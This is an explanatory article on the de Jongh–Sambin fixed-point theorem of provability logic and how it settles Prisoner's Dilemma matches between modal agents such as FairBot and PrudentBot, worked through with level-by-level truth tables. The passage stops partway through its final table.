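# The de Jongh–Sambin fixed-point theorem and how it decides matches between modal agents

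## What the de Jongh–Sambin theorem says and why it holds

The de Jongh–Sambin fixed-point theorem belongs to provability logic, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It deals with circular definitions, which arise when programs reason about each other. Suppose two programs are about to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program can read the other's source code and acts on what it can prove about the other, so each program's move depends on what is provable about the other's. It isn't obvious that such circular definitions determine exactly one outcome. In 2014, researchers working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from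 advanced AI, used the theorem to show that they do for a large class of such programs, and to compute the outcome.

### Provability as a box

The programs search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof of PA a code number, so that "there is a proof of A in PA" can itself be written as a sentence of arithmetic. The notation □A, read "box A", stands for that sentence. The symbols ⊤ and ⊥ stand for the always-true and always-false sentences, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

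Although whatever PA proves is true, PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts how Martin Löb found this in 1955, answering the logician Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is ⊥. Then □A → A is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

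Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) is what remains when one keeps the box and drops the numbers. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the constants ⊤ and ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of propositional logic, together with every formula of these two forms:

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. The principle □A → □□A follows from the axioms and rules. The axiom □(□A → A) → □A states Löb's theorem in a form that PA itself can prove. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

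For letterless formulas, those with no p or q in them, there is an easy way to see what GL proves. Picture a chain of levels 0, 1, 2, and so on, and work out the formula's truth value at each. The connectives behave as usual, and □A holds at level n when A holds at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every boxed formula holds there, even □⊥. From level 1 upwards □⊥ fails, because ⊥ fails at level 0. By the same reckoning □□⊥ holds at levels 0 and 1 and nowhere else. GL proves a letterless formula exactly when it holds at every level. (Formulas with letters need branching trees of possible worlds instead of a single chain. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that finite trees are enough.)

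Löb's axiom holds in this picture. Suppose □(□A → A) holds at level n, so that □A → A holds at every level below n. At level 0, □A holds because there are no lower levels, so A holds. Then □A holds at level 1, so A holds there too, and so on up to level n − 1, which makes □A true at level n. Löb's axiom thus expresses induction on levels, and the fixed-point theorem uses it for that purpose.

### The statement

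A formula A(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not. The theorem has two halves, both about equations of the form p ↔ A(p).

The existence part of the theorem is that if A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula F such that GL proves F ↔ A(F), and F contains only sentence letters of A(p) other than p.

Uniqueness: if GL also proves G ↔ A(G), then GL proves F ↔ G.

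Such an F is called a fixed point of A(p), or a solution of the equation. When p is the only letter in A(p), the solution is letterless. Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, states both halves as a single equivalence. GL proves ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ F), where ⊡X means X ∧ □X. So a sentence provably satisfies the circular definition exactly when it is provably equivalent to F.

Without the restriction to modalized formulas, a solution may not exist or may not be unique. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, since a formula provably equivalent to its own negation would make GL inconsistent, while every formula solves p ↔ p. In both equations p occurs outside any box, so its value at a level depends on its own value at that same level. When p occurs only inside boxes, its value depends only on values at lower levels. The restriction is not strictly necessary for existence. *Lewis and Brouwer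 Meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) points out that logicians have extended the existence half to some formulas in which p also occurs unboxed, provided those occurrences are positive (roughly, not negated). Uniqueness can still fail for such formulas, as p ↔ p shows.

The de Jongh–Sambin theorem is easy to confuse with the diagonal lemma, an older result that supplies self-referring sentences. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence S such that PA proves "S if and only if the code of S has the property". This covers far more properties than those expressible with boxes, but the lemma doesn't establish what else S is equivalent to, or whether a different sentence with the same self-description would be equivalent to S.

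The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L without finding an explicit equivalent for it. Suppose PA proves □C → C. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → C). If L is provable, then □L → C and □L are both provable, so C is provable. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □C. Together with the assumption, this gives □L → C, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, hence □L, hence C. The fixed-point theorem does give an equivalent of L in terms of C alone, as the substitution method will show.

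Uniqueness depends on the language of boxes. In *speaking of provability logic*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, Smoryński (2012) recalls that David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found that the Rosser sentence is not unique. That sentence is about whether a proof of it or a proof of its negation comes first, and GL cannot express the order of proofs.

### Why there is only one solution

Suppose F and G are letterless and both solve p ↔ A(p). Then F ↔ A(F) and G ↔ A(G) hold at every level. At level 0 every box is true whatever is inside it, and p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, so A(F) and A(G) have the same truth value there, and therefore so do F and G.

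At level 1, whether a box holds depends only on level 0, where F and G agree, so each box in A(F) has the same value as the corresponding box in A(G). Then A(F) and A(G) agree at level 1, and so do F and G. In general, if F and G agree at every level below n, they also agree at n. So F ↔ G holds at every level, and since it is letterless, GL proves it.

The same argument also produces a solution, because the equation determines the value of p at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The value stops changing after finitely many levels, so a finite combination of formulas such as □⊥ and □□⊥ can express it.

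When A(p) contains other letters, we can use Löb's theorem directly to prove that any two fixed points F and G are equivalent. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (Litak and Visser 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Because every p in A(p) is inside a box, GL proves □(F ↔ G) → (A(F) ↔ A(G)). Since F is equivalent to A(F) and G to A(G), GL also proves □(F ↔ G) → (F ↔ G). By Löb's theorem, GL then proves F ↔ G.

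These steps also work inside PA for any two sentences of arithmetic that satisfy the same modalized equation. We need this version for programs, because a program reasoning about its opponent's code gives rise to a sentence of arithmetic rather than a modal formula.

If one keeps the principle □A → □□A, the fixed-point theorem needs all of Löb's axiom, since GL is then the weakest logic in which every modalized equation has a solution, as Litak and Visser note. Without □A → □□A, some weaker logics also have fixed points. *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (Kurahashi and Okawa, 2018) shows how to construct them in logics that put several boxes where Löb's axiom has its inner one, such as □(□□A → A) → □A. These fixed points are in general less simple than those in GL.

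### Finding the solution by substitution

The simplest case is an equation whose right-hand side is a single boxed formula, p ↔ □B(p). Substituting ⊤ for p once on the right-hand side gives the solution, □B(⊤).

Let S be the candidate fixed point, □B(⊤). Suppose S holds at some level. Then B(⊤) holds at every lower level, and so does S. S and ⊤ are therefore interchangeable at those levels, so B(S) holds at all of them too, and □B(S) holds at the original level. Now suppose S fails at some level, and consider the lowest level where it fails. S is true at every level below that one, so B(S) and B(⊤) agree there. Since B(⊤) fails at one of these lower levels, B(S) fails there too, which makes □B(S) false at the original level. So S ↔ □B(S) holds at every level. The same reasoning works for trees of worlds, so B may contain other letters.

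The first example is Henkin's sentence, which satisfies p ↔ □p. Here B(p) is p, so the solution is □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. This agrees with Löb's result that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

A formula A(p) with one box and something around it has the form B(□D(p)), where D(p) is inside the box and B is around it. The solution is B(□D(B(⊤))). To derive it, let q be □D(p). Then p is B(q), so q has to satisfy q ↔ □D(B(q)). This is the simple case again, so q is □D(B(⊤)), and substituting that into B(q) gives p.

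Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. Here B is negation and D(p) is p, so B(⊤) is ⊥ and the solution is ¬□⊥. Evaluating p level by level gives the same answer. At level 0 the box is true, so p is false. Because p is false at level 0, the box is false at level 1 and every higher level, so p is true at all of them. The formula ¬□⊥ is likewise false at level 0 and true at every other level. So the sentence Gödel built by diagonalization is provably equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent, which doesn't refer to itself.

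The same method works for the sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem. L satisfies p ↔ (□p → q), with q standing for C. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ⊤ → q, which is equivalent to q, so the solution is □q → q. L is therefore equivalent to □C → C, which the proof assumed PA could prove.

The same idea works for formulas with several boxes, but it takes more steps. Arbital's online explainer *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives the recipe. Suppose A(p) is B(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)). For each i from 1 to k, we replace only the i-th box, □Dᵢ(p), by ⊤ in the original formula. The resulting formula has one box fewer, and we solve it to get Hᵢ. The solution of the original equation is then B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

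To see why, let F be the true solution, and compare □D₁(H₁) with □D₁(F). Wherever □D₁(H₁) holds, it also holds at all lower levels, so replacing the first box by ⊤ made no difference there. H₁ therefore satisfies the original equation up to that level, and by uniqueness it coincides with F, so □D₁(F) holds too. At the lowest level where □D₁(H₁) fails, H₁ and F coincide at every level below, so □D₁(F) fails as well. A boxed formula that fails at one level also fails at all higher ones, so the two boxes agree at every level. The same holds for the other boxes.

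The equation p ↔ (□p → □¬p) is a small example. It makes p equivalent to the claim that p is provable only if it is refutable. Replacing □p by ⊤ gives p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥. Replacing □¬p by ⊤ makes the right-hand side true, so the solution is ⊤. Substituting □⊥ for p in the first box and ⊤ for p in the second gives □□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. This sentence is false at level 1 and true at every other level, as the original equation requires.

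Another method, which Kurahashi and Okawa credit to Per Lindström, is to give each box its own unknown, solve for one unknown while treating the rest as ordinary letters, substitute the answer into the remaining equations, and repeat. This also handles several circular definitions that refer to one another, which is what two programs produce. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) describes this simultaneous version of the theorem as a well-known extension.

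### Who proved it

Sources give slightly different dates for the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the independent proofs by Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin to 1975. Visser and Litak date de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974 and Sambin's publication to 1976. They credit uniqueness to de Jongh, Sambin and Claudio Bernardi independently, whereas Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, mention only Bernardi.

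Smoryński, who was in Amsterdam at the time, remembers de Jongh telling him that he and Löb had proved uniqueness. Smoryński replied that existence had to follow by Beth's theorem. This is a result from ordinary logic that if a condition leaves only one possibility for a term, then some formula defines that term explicitly. But nobody had proved Beth's theorem for provability logic. Smoryński soon proved the letterless case, and while he was away for Christmas, de Jongh proved the full result using models. Bernardi, in Siena, had meanwhile proved uniqueness and the same letterless case. Smoryński published a proof through Beth's theorem in 1978.

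Later proofs mostly aimed at clarity or at computation. Reidhaar-Olson (1990), in *A new proof of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic*, gave a proof that uses possible worlds. According to Sambin (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, her teacher George Boolos thought it clearer than Sambin's original syntactic proof. The treatment of several boxes above follows the version of her argument in van Benthem's 2024 note, *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*. Van Benthem also compares the theorem to definition by recursion in set theory, since in both, each stage depends only on earlier ones. Fitting (1995), in *A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints*, programmed a method that the literature had dismissed as too unwieldy for practice and found that it worked well enough on formulas that weren't too complicated.

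In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) reported a proof of both existence and uniqueness in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. They wrote it in Lean 4, a system in which a computer verifies every step. An earlier Lean proof by Gignoux covered only formulas that begin with □ or its dual ◇ (◇A means ¬□¬A). The new proof covers every modalized formula, and Lean can compute the fixed points from it, though someone has to enter the required derivations by hand. Saitou and Noguchi also gave a machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem for PA, which justifies the step from GL back to arithmetic.

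## Writing a match between two agents as equations

The 2014 framework grew out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in April 2013. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire describes the setting from a programmer's side. You write one of the two programs, which returns either C (cooperate) or D (defect), and you keep whatever it wins.

In the mathematical version, an agent is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. Putting the code number of Y in place of the variable in X gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false, so X(Y) can be read as "X cooperates with Y". Any program can be written as a formula like this, but some of these formulas describe agents that no ordinary computer could run. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* describes them as programs with an oracle,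 an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given statement has a proof. The search for a proof then has no time limit, and the agent can act on the answer that no proof exists.

If two programs each choose a move by running the other and copying its move, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever returns an answer. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with some small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent, so that one of the nested simulations eventually stops.

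Another option is to compare source code. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A standard trick called quining lets a program refer to its own code, and the diagonal lemma does the same for formulas. LaVictoire and colleagues credit the idea of CliqueBot to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting something else, since CliqueBot would defect against it. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect against it. A list of acceptable opponents helps only if the programmers anticipated each other's programs.

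### Four agents

The agents in the 2014 framework look for proofs about what the opponent does, however its programmer wrote it. Two of them ignore the opponent altogether. CooperateBot (CB) always returns C and DefectBot (DB) always returns D:

CB(X) ↔ ⊤

DB(X) ↔ ⊥

FairBot (FB) has one test. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it returns C, and otherwise it returns D. "PA proves" becomes a box, and the "otherwise" needs no symbol of its own, because an agent defects whenever its formula is false:

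FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because PA proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, when it could score higher by defecting. LaVictoire thinks this weakness matters because any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. For example, a rock that happens not to fall on you can count as a CooperateBot, and you don't want to make concessions to it.

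PrudentBot (PB) adds a second test. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test.

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The ¬□⊥ is needed because □ refers only to proofs in PA. PA+1 is PA with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom, so PA+1 proves A exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → A. The formula □(¬□⊥ → A) therefore expresses a proof search in PA+1.

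PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because PA can't prove that a search for proofs in PA will fail. When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot's move is ⊥, so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, and "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥. PA can't prove ¬□⊥, by Gödel's second theorem, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If both searches used PA, the second would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. LaVictoire and colleagues note that this variant couldn't cooperate with itself either. They add that going higher than PA+1 in the second search is safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

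The brackets in PrudentBot's formula are easy to get wrong. Arbital's *Modal combat* puts both tests in a single box, as □[x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB)]. A single box is fine, since □(A ∧ B) is equivalent to □A ∧ □B, but ∧ conventionally binds more tightly than →, so x(PB) becomes part of the "if". Against DefectBot, the "if" is then false, so the implication is true and PrudentBot cooperates.

### Modal agents and rank

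A modal agent is any agent X for which there is a formula φ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and φ must be fully modalized, meaning that every letter in it is inside a box. X's move therefore depends only on what is provable about how Z plays against X and against the simpler agents.

"Simpler" means "of lower rank". An agent whose formula mentions no other agents has rank 0, and any other agent has a rank one higher than the highest-ranked agent it mentions. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot mentions DefectBot, so it has rank 1. (Arbital also uses "rank" for the greatest number of nested boxes in a formula, which is a different quantity.)

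PrudentBot has to mention another agent, because no agent of rank 0 (one that mentions no other agents) can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. Suppose X has rank 0 and it and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves X(FB), so PA proves X(FB) and hence also □X(FB). Since □X(FB) is FairBot's move against X, PA proves that this move is equivalent to ⊤, just like CooperateBot's. X's formula therefore gets the same input in both matches, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

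### The equations of a match

To turn a match between two modal agents into something the fixed-point theorem can solve:

1. Check that every term about an opponent's move is inside a box. An agent with the formula X(Z) ↔ Z(X), which just copies its opponent, fails this check. Two of them produce the equation p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. This is the logical counterpart of two programs simulating each other forever.
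2. List the side matches. If X's formula mentions Y₁, you need to know how the opponent plays against Y₁, which may call for further side matches. Each one replaces a player with an agent of lower rank, so the sum of the two players' ranks keeps falling and the list is finite.
3. Solve the side matches, starting with the lowest ranks, and put the answers into the main equations.
4. Substitute one player's formula into the other's, so that only one unknown is left.

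PrudentBot against itself needs all four steps. Call the two copies PB₁ and PB₂. Let p be PB₁(PB₂), let q be PB₂(PB₁), and let r be PrudentBot's move against DefectBot, which is the side match. The definitions give

p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)

q ↔ □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)

r ↔ □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊥)

The last line is PrudentBot's formula with DefectBot as the opponent. DefectBot's moves against PrudentBot and against itself are both ⊥, so no unknowns remain on the right, and r only needs simplifying. Substituting the second line into the first leaves

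p ↔ □(□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)

After we substitute the answer for r, p is the only letter left in this equation. It occurs only inside boxes, so the equation has exactly one solution.

Using two names lets the equations also cover two PrudentBots written by different programmers, whose code may differ. If both players are the same program, the single equation p ↔ □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) is enough.

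### Why the solution is the actual move

Solving the equation gives a modal formula, whereas PB₁(PB₂) is a sentence of arithmetic about two particular pieces of code, and its truth doesn't depend on the equation. The framework's central theorem is that PA proves the two equivalent, and its proof works for any modal agents X and Y.

We can first assume that the theorem holds for the side matches, because their ranks are lower. PA then proves each side match equivalent to a letterless formula, which can replace it in the definitions of X and Y.

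This leaves one sentence for each player, X(Y) and Y(X). PA proves that X(Y) is equivalent to a formula containing Y(X), and that Y(X) is equivalent to a formula containing X(Y). Substituting the second equivalence into the first gives a PA proof that X(Y) satisfies an equation p ↔ A(p), where p appears only inside boxes.

The existence half of the de Jongh–Sambin theorem gives a letterless F that solves this equation in GL. So F, read as a sentence of arithmetic, satisfies the same equation in PA as X(Y) does.

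PA therefore proves that two sentences of arithmetic, one from the agents' code and one from modal logic, satisfy the same modalized equation. By the version of uniqueness that works inside PA, the two sentences are provably equivalent, so X cooperates with Y exactly when F is true.

Existence alone wouldn't have been enough. It would have given some solution to the equation, with no guarantee that the programs' behavior matched it.

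### When different definitions give the same agent

The formula F depends only on the modal formulas of the agents involved, so nothing else about the agents' code can affect a match between modal agents. If two programmers write FairBot in different languages, with different ways of numbering formulas, every modal agent will take the same action against both versions.

A related theorem covers opponents that aren't modal agents. Two agents Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. If they are, any modal agent X makes the same move against both. X's formula takes as inputs only what the opponent does against X and against some simpler agents. PA proves those inputs equivalent for Y and Z, so it proves the outputs equivalent too.

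This rules out CliqueBot as a modal agent. If we add a comment to CliqueBot's code but still have the new program compare its opponents with the original text, the two programs are behaviorally equivalent. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the new program.

The definition of a modal agent doesn't let an agent's formula mention its own move, but allowing this inside a box would add no new agents. Suppose X's formula for X(Z), its move against Z, also contains X(Z) inside a box. If we treat X(Z) as the unknown p and the opponent's moves as ordinary letters, the fixed-point theorem gives a solution for p that contains only the opponent's moves, still inside boxes. By uniqueness, PA proves that X(Z) is equivalent to this solution, so X is a modal agent. Letting formulas mention the simpler agents' moves against Z adds no new agents either, because we can replace those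 moves with the simpler agents' definitions.

This happened with a FairBot based on Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem named after James Payor. The lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, it also proves x. According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, its appeal is that it is simpler than Löb's theorem and might extend to probabilistic reasoning, where Löb's theorem breaks down. Andrew Critch proposed it as a basis for cooperation in a 2023 post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, and in March 2026 *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a "Payorian FairBot" built on it. Write P for the agent's own cooperation and Q for its opponent's:

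P ↔ □(□P → Q)

The Payorian FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates whenever the agent's own cooperation is provable. This is equivalent to FairBot's policy, which is to cooperate if Q is provable. The right-hand side of the Payorian equation is a single boxed formula, so substituting ⊤ for P there solves the equation. The result is □(□⊤ → Q), which simplifies to □Q because □⊤ is equivalent to ⊤. A follow-up post in July 2026 was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

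The longer formula is still useful because it makes cooperation easier to prove. Suppose two Payorian FairBots play each other and P fails at some level. Then □P → Q fails at some lower level m, so □P holds at m and Q fails there. Because Q fails at m, □Q → P fails at some level below m, and so P fails at that level. But □P holds at m, which means that P holds at every level below m. This is a contradiction, so P never fails.

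This argument works even if the levels have no bottom. With the original formulas, P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □P, each failure only leads to another at a lower level, and the contradiction comes from running out of levels. That step uses Löb's axiom. With the Payorian version, we still need the axiom to prove that the two formulas define the same agent.

*Is there only one FairBot?* reports that an earlier definition by Vladimir Slepnev also comes out equivalent to □Q, and asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is FairBot in disguise. A reply to the post shows that this is true if no box occurs inside another, and false otherwise. The counterexample is

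P ↔ □□Q

This agent cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable, since PA proves only true statements, and it cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot its formula becomes □□⊥, while FairBot's becomes □⊥, and these differ at level 1. The difference affects PrudentBot's second test. The new agent passes only if PA+1 proves ¬□□⊥, which amounts to PA+1 proving its own consistency. PA+1 cannot do this, so PrudentBot defects against this agent, although it cooperates with FairBot.

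## Solving the equations and reading off the moves

PrudentBot's defection against the double-box agent is one result of a method that settles any match between two modal agents. The method extends the level-by-level calculation that solved Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p. A match has several unknowns, so the calculation needs a table:

1. Write down the equations for the match and its side matches. Make a column for each distinct boxed formula in them and for each move.
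2. At level 0, mark every box true and compute the moves from the boxes.
3. Go up one level. □A is true in the new row if □A and A were both true in the row before, and false otherwise. Then compute the moves again.
4. Stop when the boxes in a new row have the same values as in the row before.

Step 3 needs only the preceding row, because the value of □A there already records whether A held at every level further down.

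Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let p and q be their moves. The equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

| Level | □p | □q | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | T | T | T |

The boxes have the same values in both rows, so the table is complete and both FairBots cooperate.

A table can be filled in without first solving the side matches or substituting one player's formula into the other's. *A primer on provability logic* states that uniqueness inside PA also holds for several modalized equations at once, so the columns describe the players' actual moves.

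### Why the table stops

If □A is false at some level, then A is false at some lower level. That same failure of A makes □A false at every higher level too, so each box changes value at most once as the levels go up.

Each row also determines the next one. If the boxes have the same truth values in two consecutive rows, the moves are the same too, and every later row repeats them. Until then, at least one box turns false at each new level. With N distinct boxed formulas, there can be at most N such changes, so the rows stop changing by level N.

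Arbital's explainer on the fixed-point theorem gives a slightly lower bound, with the proof marked as "coming soon". Under that bound, the solution differs from its final value at fewer than N levels. But Gödel's equation, which the explainer uses as its example, has one box, and its solution differs from its final value at one level. The correct bound is "at most N".

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that a box changes value at most once and concludes that a modal agent's move eventually settles, however its opponent behaves at each level. The post applies this to matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Given any finite list of modal agents for one side, some modal agent for the other side beats them all. At each level, that agent makes the choice that would have won one level lower. Once an opponent's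 choice settles, the agent's choice settles too, and the agent wins. The agent can stop adjusting at a level where its choice has settled against every opponent on the list, which keeps its formula finite.

### From the last row to the actual move

The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, and it holds only at levels 0 to n − 1. If a move has settled by level N, some combination of □⊥, □²⊥, …, □ᴺ⊥ has the same value as the move at every level, and PA proves the two equivalent.

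The move is cooperation exactly when that combination is true as a statement of arithmetic. PA proves only true statements, so it doesn't prove ⊥, and □⊥ is therefore false. Then PA doesn't prove □⊥, so □□⊥ is false, and so on. The formulas □⊥ to □ᴺ⊥ are also false at every level from N upwards, so the combination has the same truth value in arithmetic as in the settled rows, and we can read the move off the last row.

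The earlier rows show how strong a theory must be to prove the move. PA+k amounts to PA with the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥, which holds from level k upwards. So PA+k proves cooperation exactly when the agent's column is true at every level from k upwards, and defection exactly when the column is false at all those levels.

For example, FairBot's move against DefectBot is given by □⊥, which is true at level 0 and false at every higher level, so PA+1, but not PA, proves that FairBot defects.

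### Why two FairBots don't defect

It would seem just as consistent for two FairBots to defect against each other, each finding no proof that the other cooperates. LaVictoire attributes the actual result to the fact that FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate and defects by default. To see the effect of this, we can reverse the rule. Consider an agent that defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates:

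X(Z) ↔ ¬□¬Z(X)

When two such agents play each other, every box is true at level 0, so both moves are false, meaning both agents defect. The boxes are still true at level 1 because both agents defected at level 0. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so both agents defect, and PA proves that they do.

In a comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a reader suggests thinking of the levels as days. A FairBot cooperates today if its opponent cooperated on every earlier day. On the first day there are no earlier days, so this condition is trivially true and two FairBots both cooperate, then and every day after. If the rule is instead to defect today if the opponent defected on every earlier day, both agents defect on the first day for the same reason and keep defecting.

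### PrudentBot's matches

In the equations for PrudentBot against itself, p and q are the two copies' moves, and r is PrudentBot's move against DefectBot. The equation for r simplifies to r ↔ □⊥, because its other box, □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊥), is true at every level. The equation for p is

p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r)

and the equation for q is the same with □p in place of □q. Since p and q always have the same value, they can share a column.

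| Level | □⊥ | r | □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) | □p, □q | p, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | T | T | T |

Both copies of PrudentBot cooperate, and PA proves that they do. PrudentBot's second test succeeds because r is false wherever □⊥ is false. FairBot's move against DefectBot is also □⊥, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

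Now suppose that PrudentBot used PA for both tests. The second test becomes □¬r, and r is still equivalent to □⊥.

| Level | r | □¬r | □p, □q | p, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | F |
| 2 | F | F | F | F |

This version defects against itself. It cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so ¬r is false there and □¬r is false from level 1 upwards. In the original version, the condition ¬□⊥ exempts level 0 from the second test.

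CooperateBot always cooperates, so its move against DefectBot is ⊤. PrudentBot's first test is □⊤, which always succeeds, and its second is □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤).

| Level | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ → ¬⊤ | PB(CB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T |
| 2 | F | F | F |

PrudentBot's move is □□⊥, which is false, so it defects. LaVictoire states that PA+2 proves that it defects. PA+1 doesn't prove it, because PrudentBot still cooperates at level 1 in the table.

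### A match that takes longer to settle

The double-box agent from the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?* follows the rule X(Z) ↔ □□Z(X). Let p be PrudentBot's move against X, let x be X's move against PrudentBot, and let s be X's move against DefectBot:

p ↔ □x ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬s)

x ↔ □□p

s ↔ □□⊥

| Level | □⊥ | s | □(¬□⊥ → ¬s) | □x | p | □p | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
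| 1 | F | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | F | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | F | F | F | T | F | F | T |
| 4 | F | F | F | T | F | F | F |
| 5 | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |

Every box is false at level 5, so no truth values change at later levels. PrudentBot's move is □□⊥ and X's is □□□□⊥, so both defect. PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects, but proving that X defects requires PA+4.

X's move is true at the first four levels, but that isn't enough to conclude that X cooperates. At least one box turns false at every new level, so the calculation isn't finished.

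If PrudentBot's second search used PA+2 instead of PA+1, its test would be □(¬□□⊥ → ¬s). Since s is □□⊥, that test would succeed at every level, so the equations would reduce to p ↔ □x and x ↔ □□p, and both agents would cooperate.

### Two errors in an online explainer

The same method exposes two errors in Arbital's *Modal combat*. The page introduces the subject with two agents. The first, φ, is FairBot, defined by φ(x) ↔ □x(φ). The second, ψ, cooperates when PA doesn't prove that its opponent will, so ψ(x) ↔ ¬□x(ψ). Let u be ψ(φ) and v be φ(ψ). Then u ↔ ¬□v and v ↔ □u.

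| Level | □u | □v | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | F | T |
| 1 | F | T | F | F |
| 2 | F | F | T | F |

So ψ(φ) is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which is true. Arbital gives a longer, equivalent formula for ψ(φ) but wrongly calls it arithmetically false. Its conclusion that φ(ψ) is false is still correct.

Only ψ's sentence is true, so ψ cooperates and FairBot defects, which gives FairBot the highest payoff in the game. FairBot defects because it needs a proof in PA that ψ cooperates, and PA can't prove this, although PA+2 can.

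The other error is the missing pair of brackets in Arbital's formula for PrudentBot. As written, the formula defines a different agent, M:

M(x) ↔ □[(x(M) ∧ ¬□⊥) → ¬x(DB)]

M cooperates with DefectBot but not with itself. Let m be M's move against a copy of itself. Since M(DB) is ⊤, the equation is m ↔ □[(m ∧ ¬□⊥) → ⊥].

| Level | □⊥ | m | (m ∧ ¬□⊥) → ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | T | F |
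| 2 | F | F | T |

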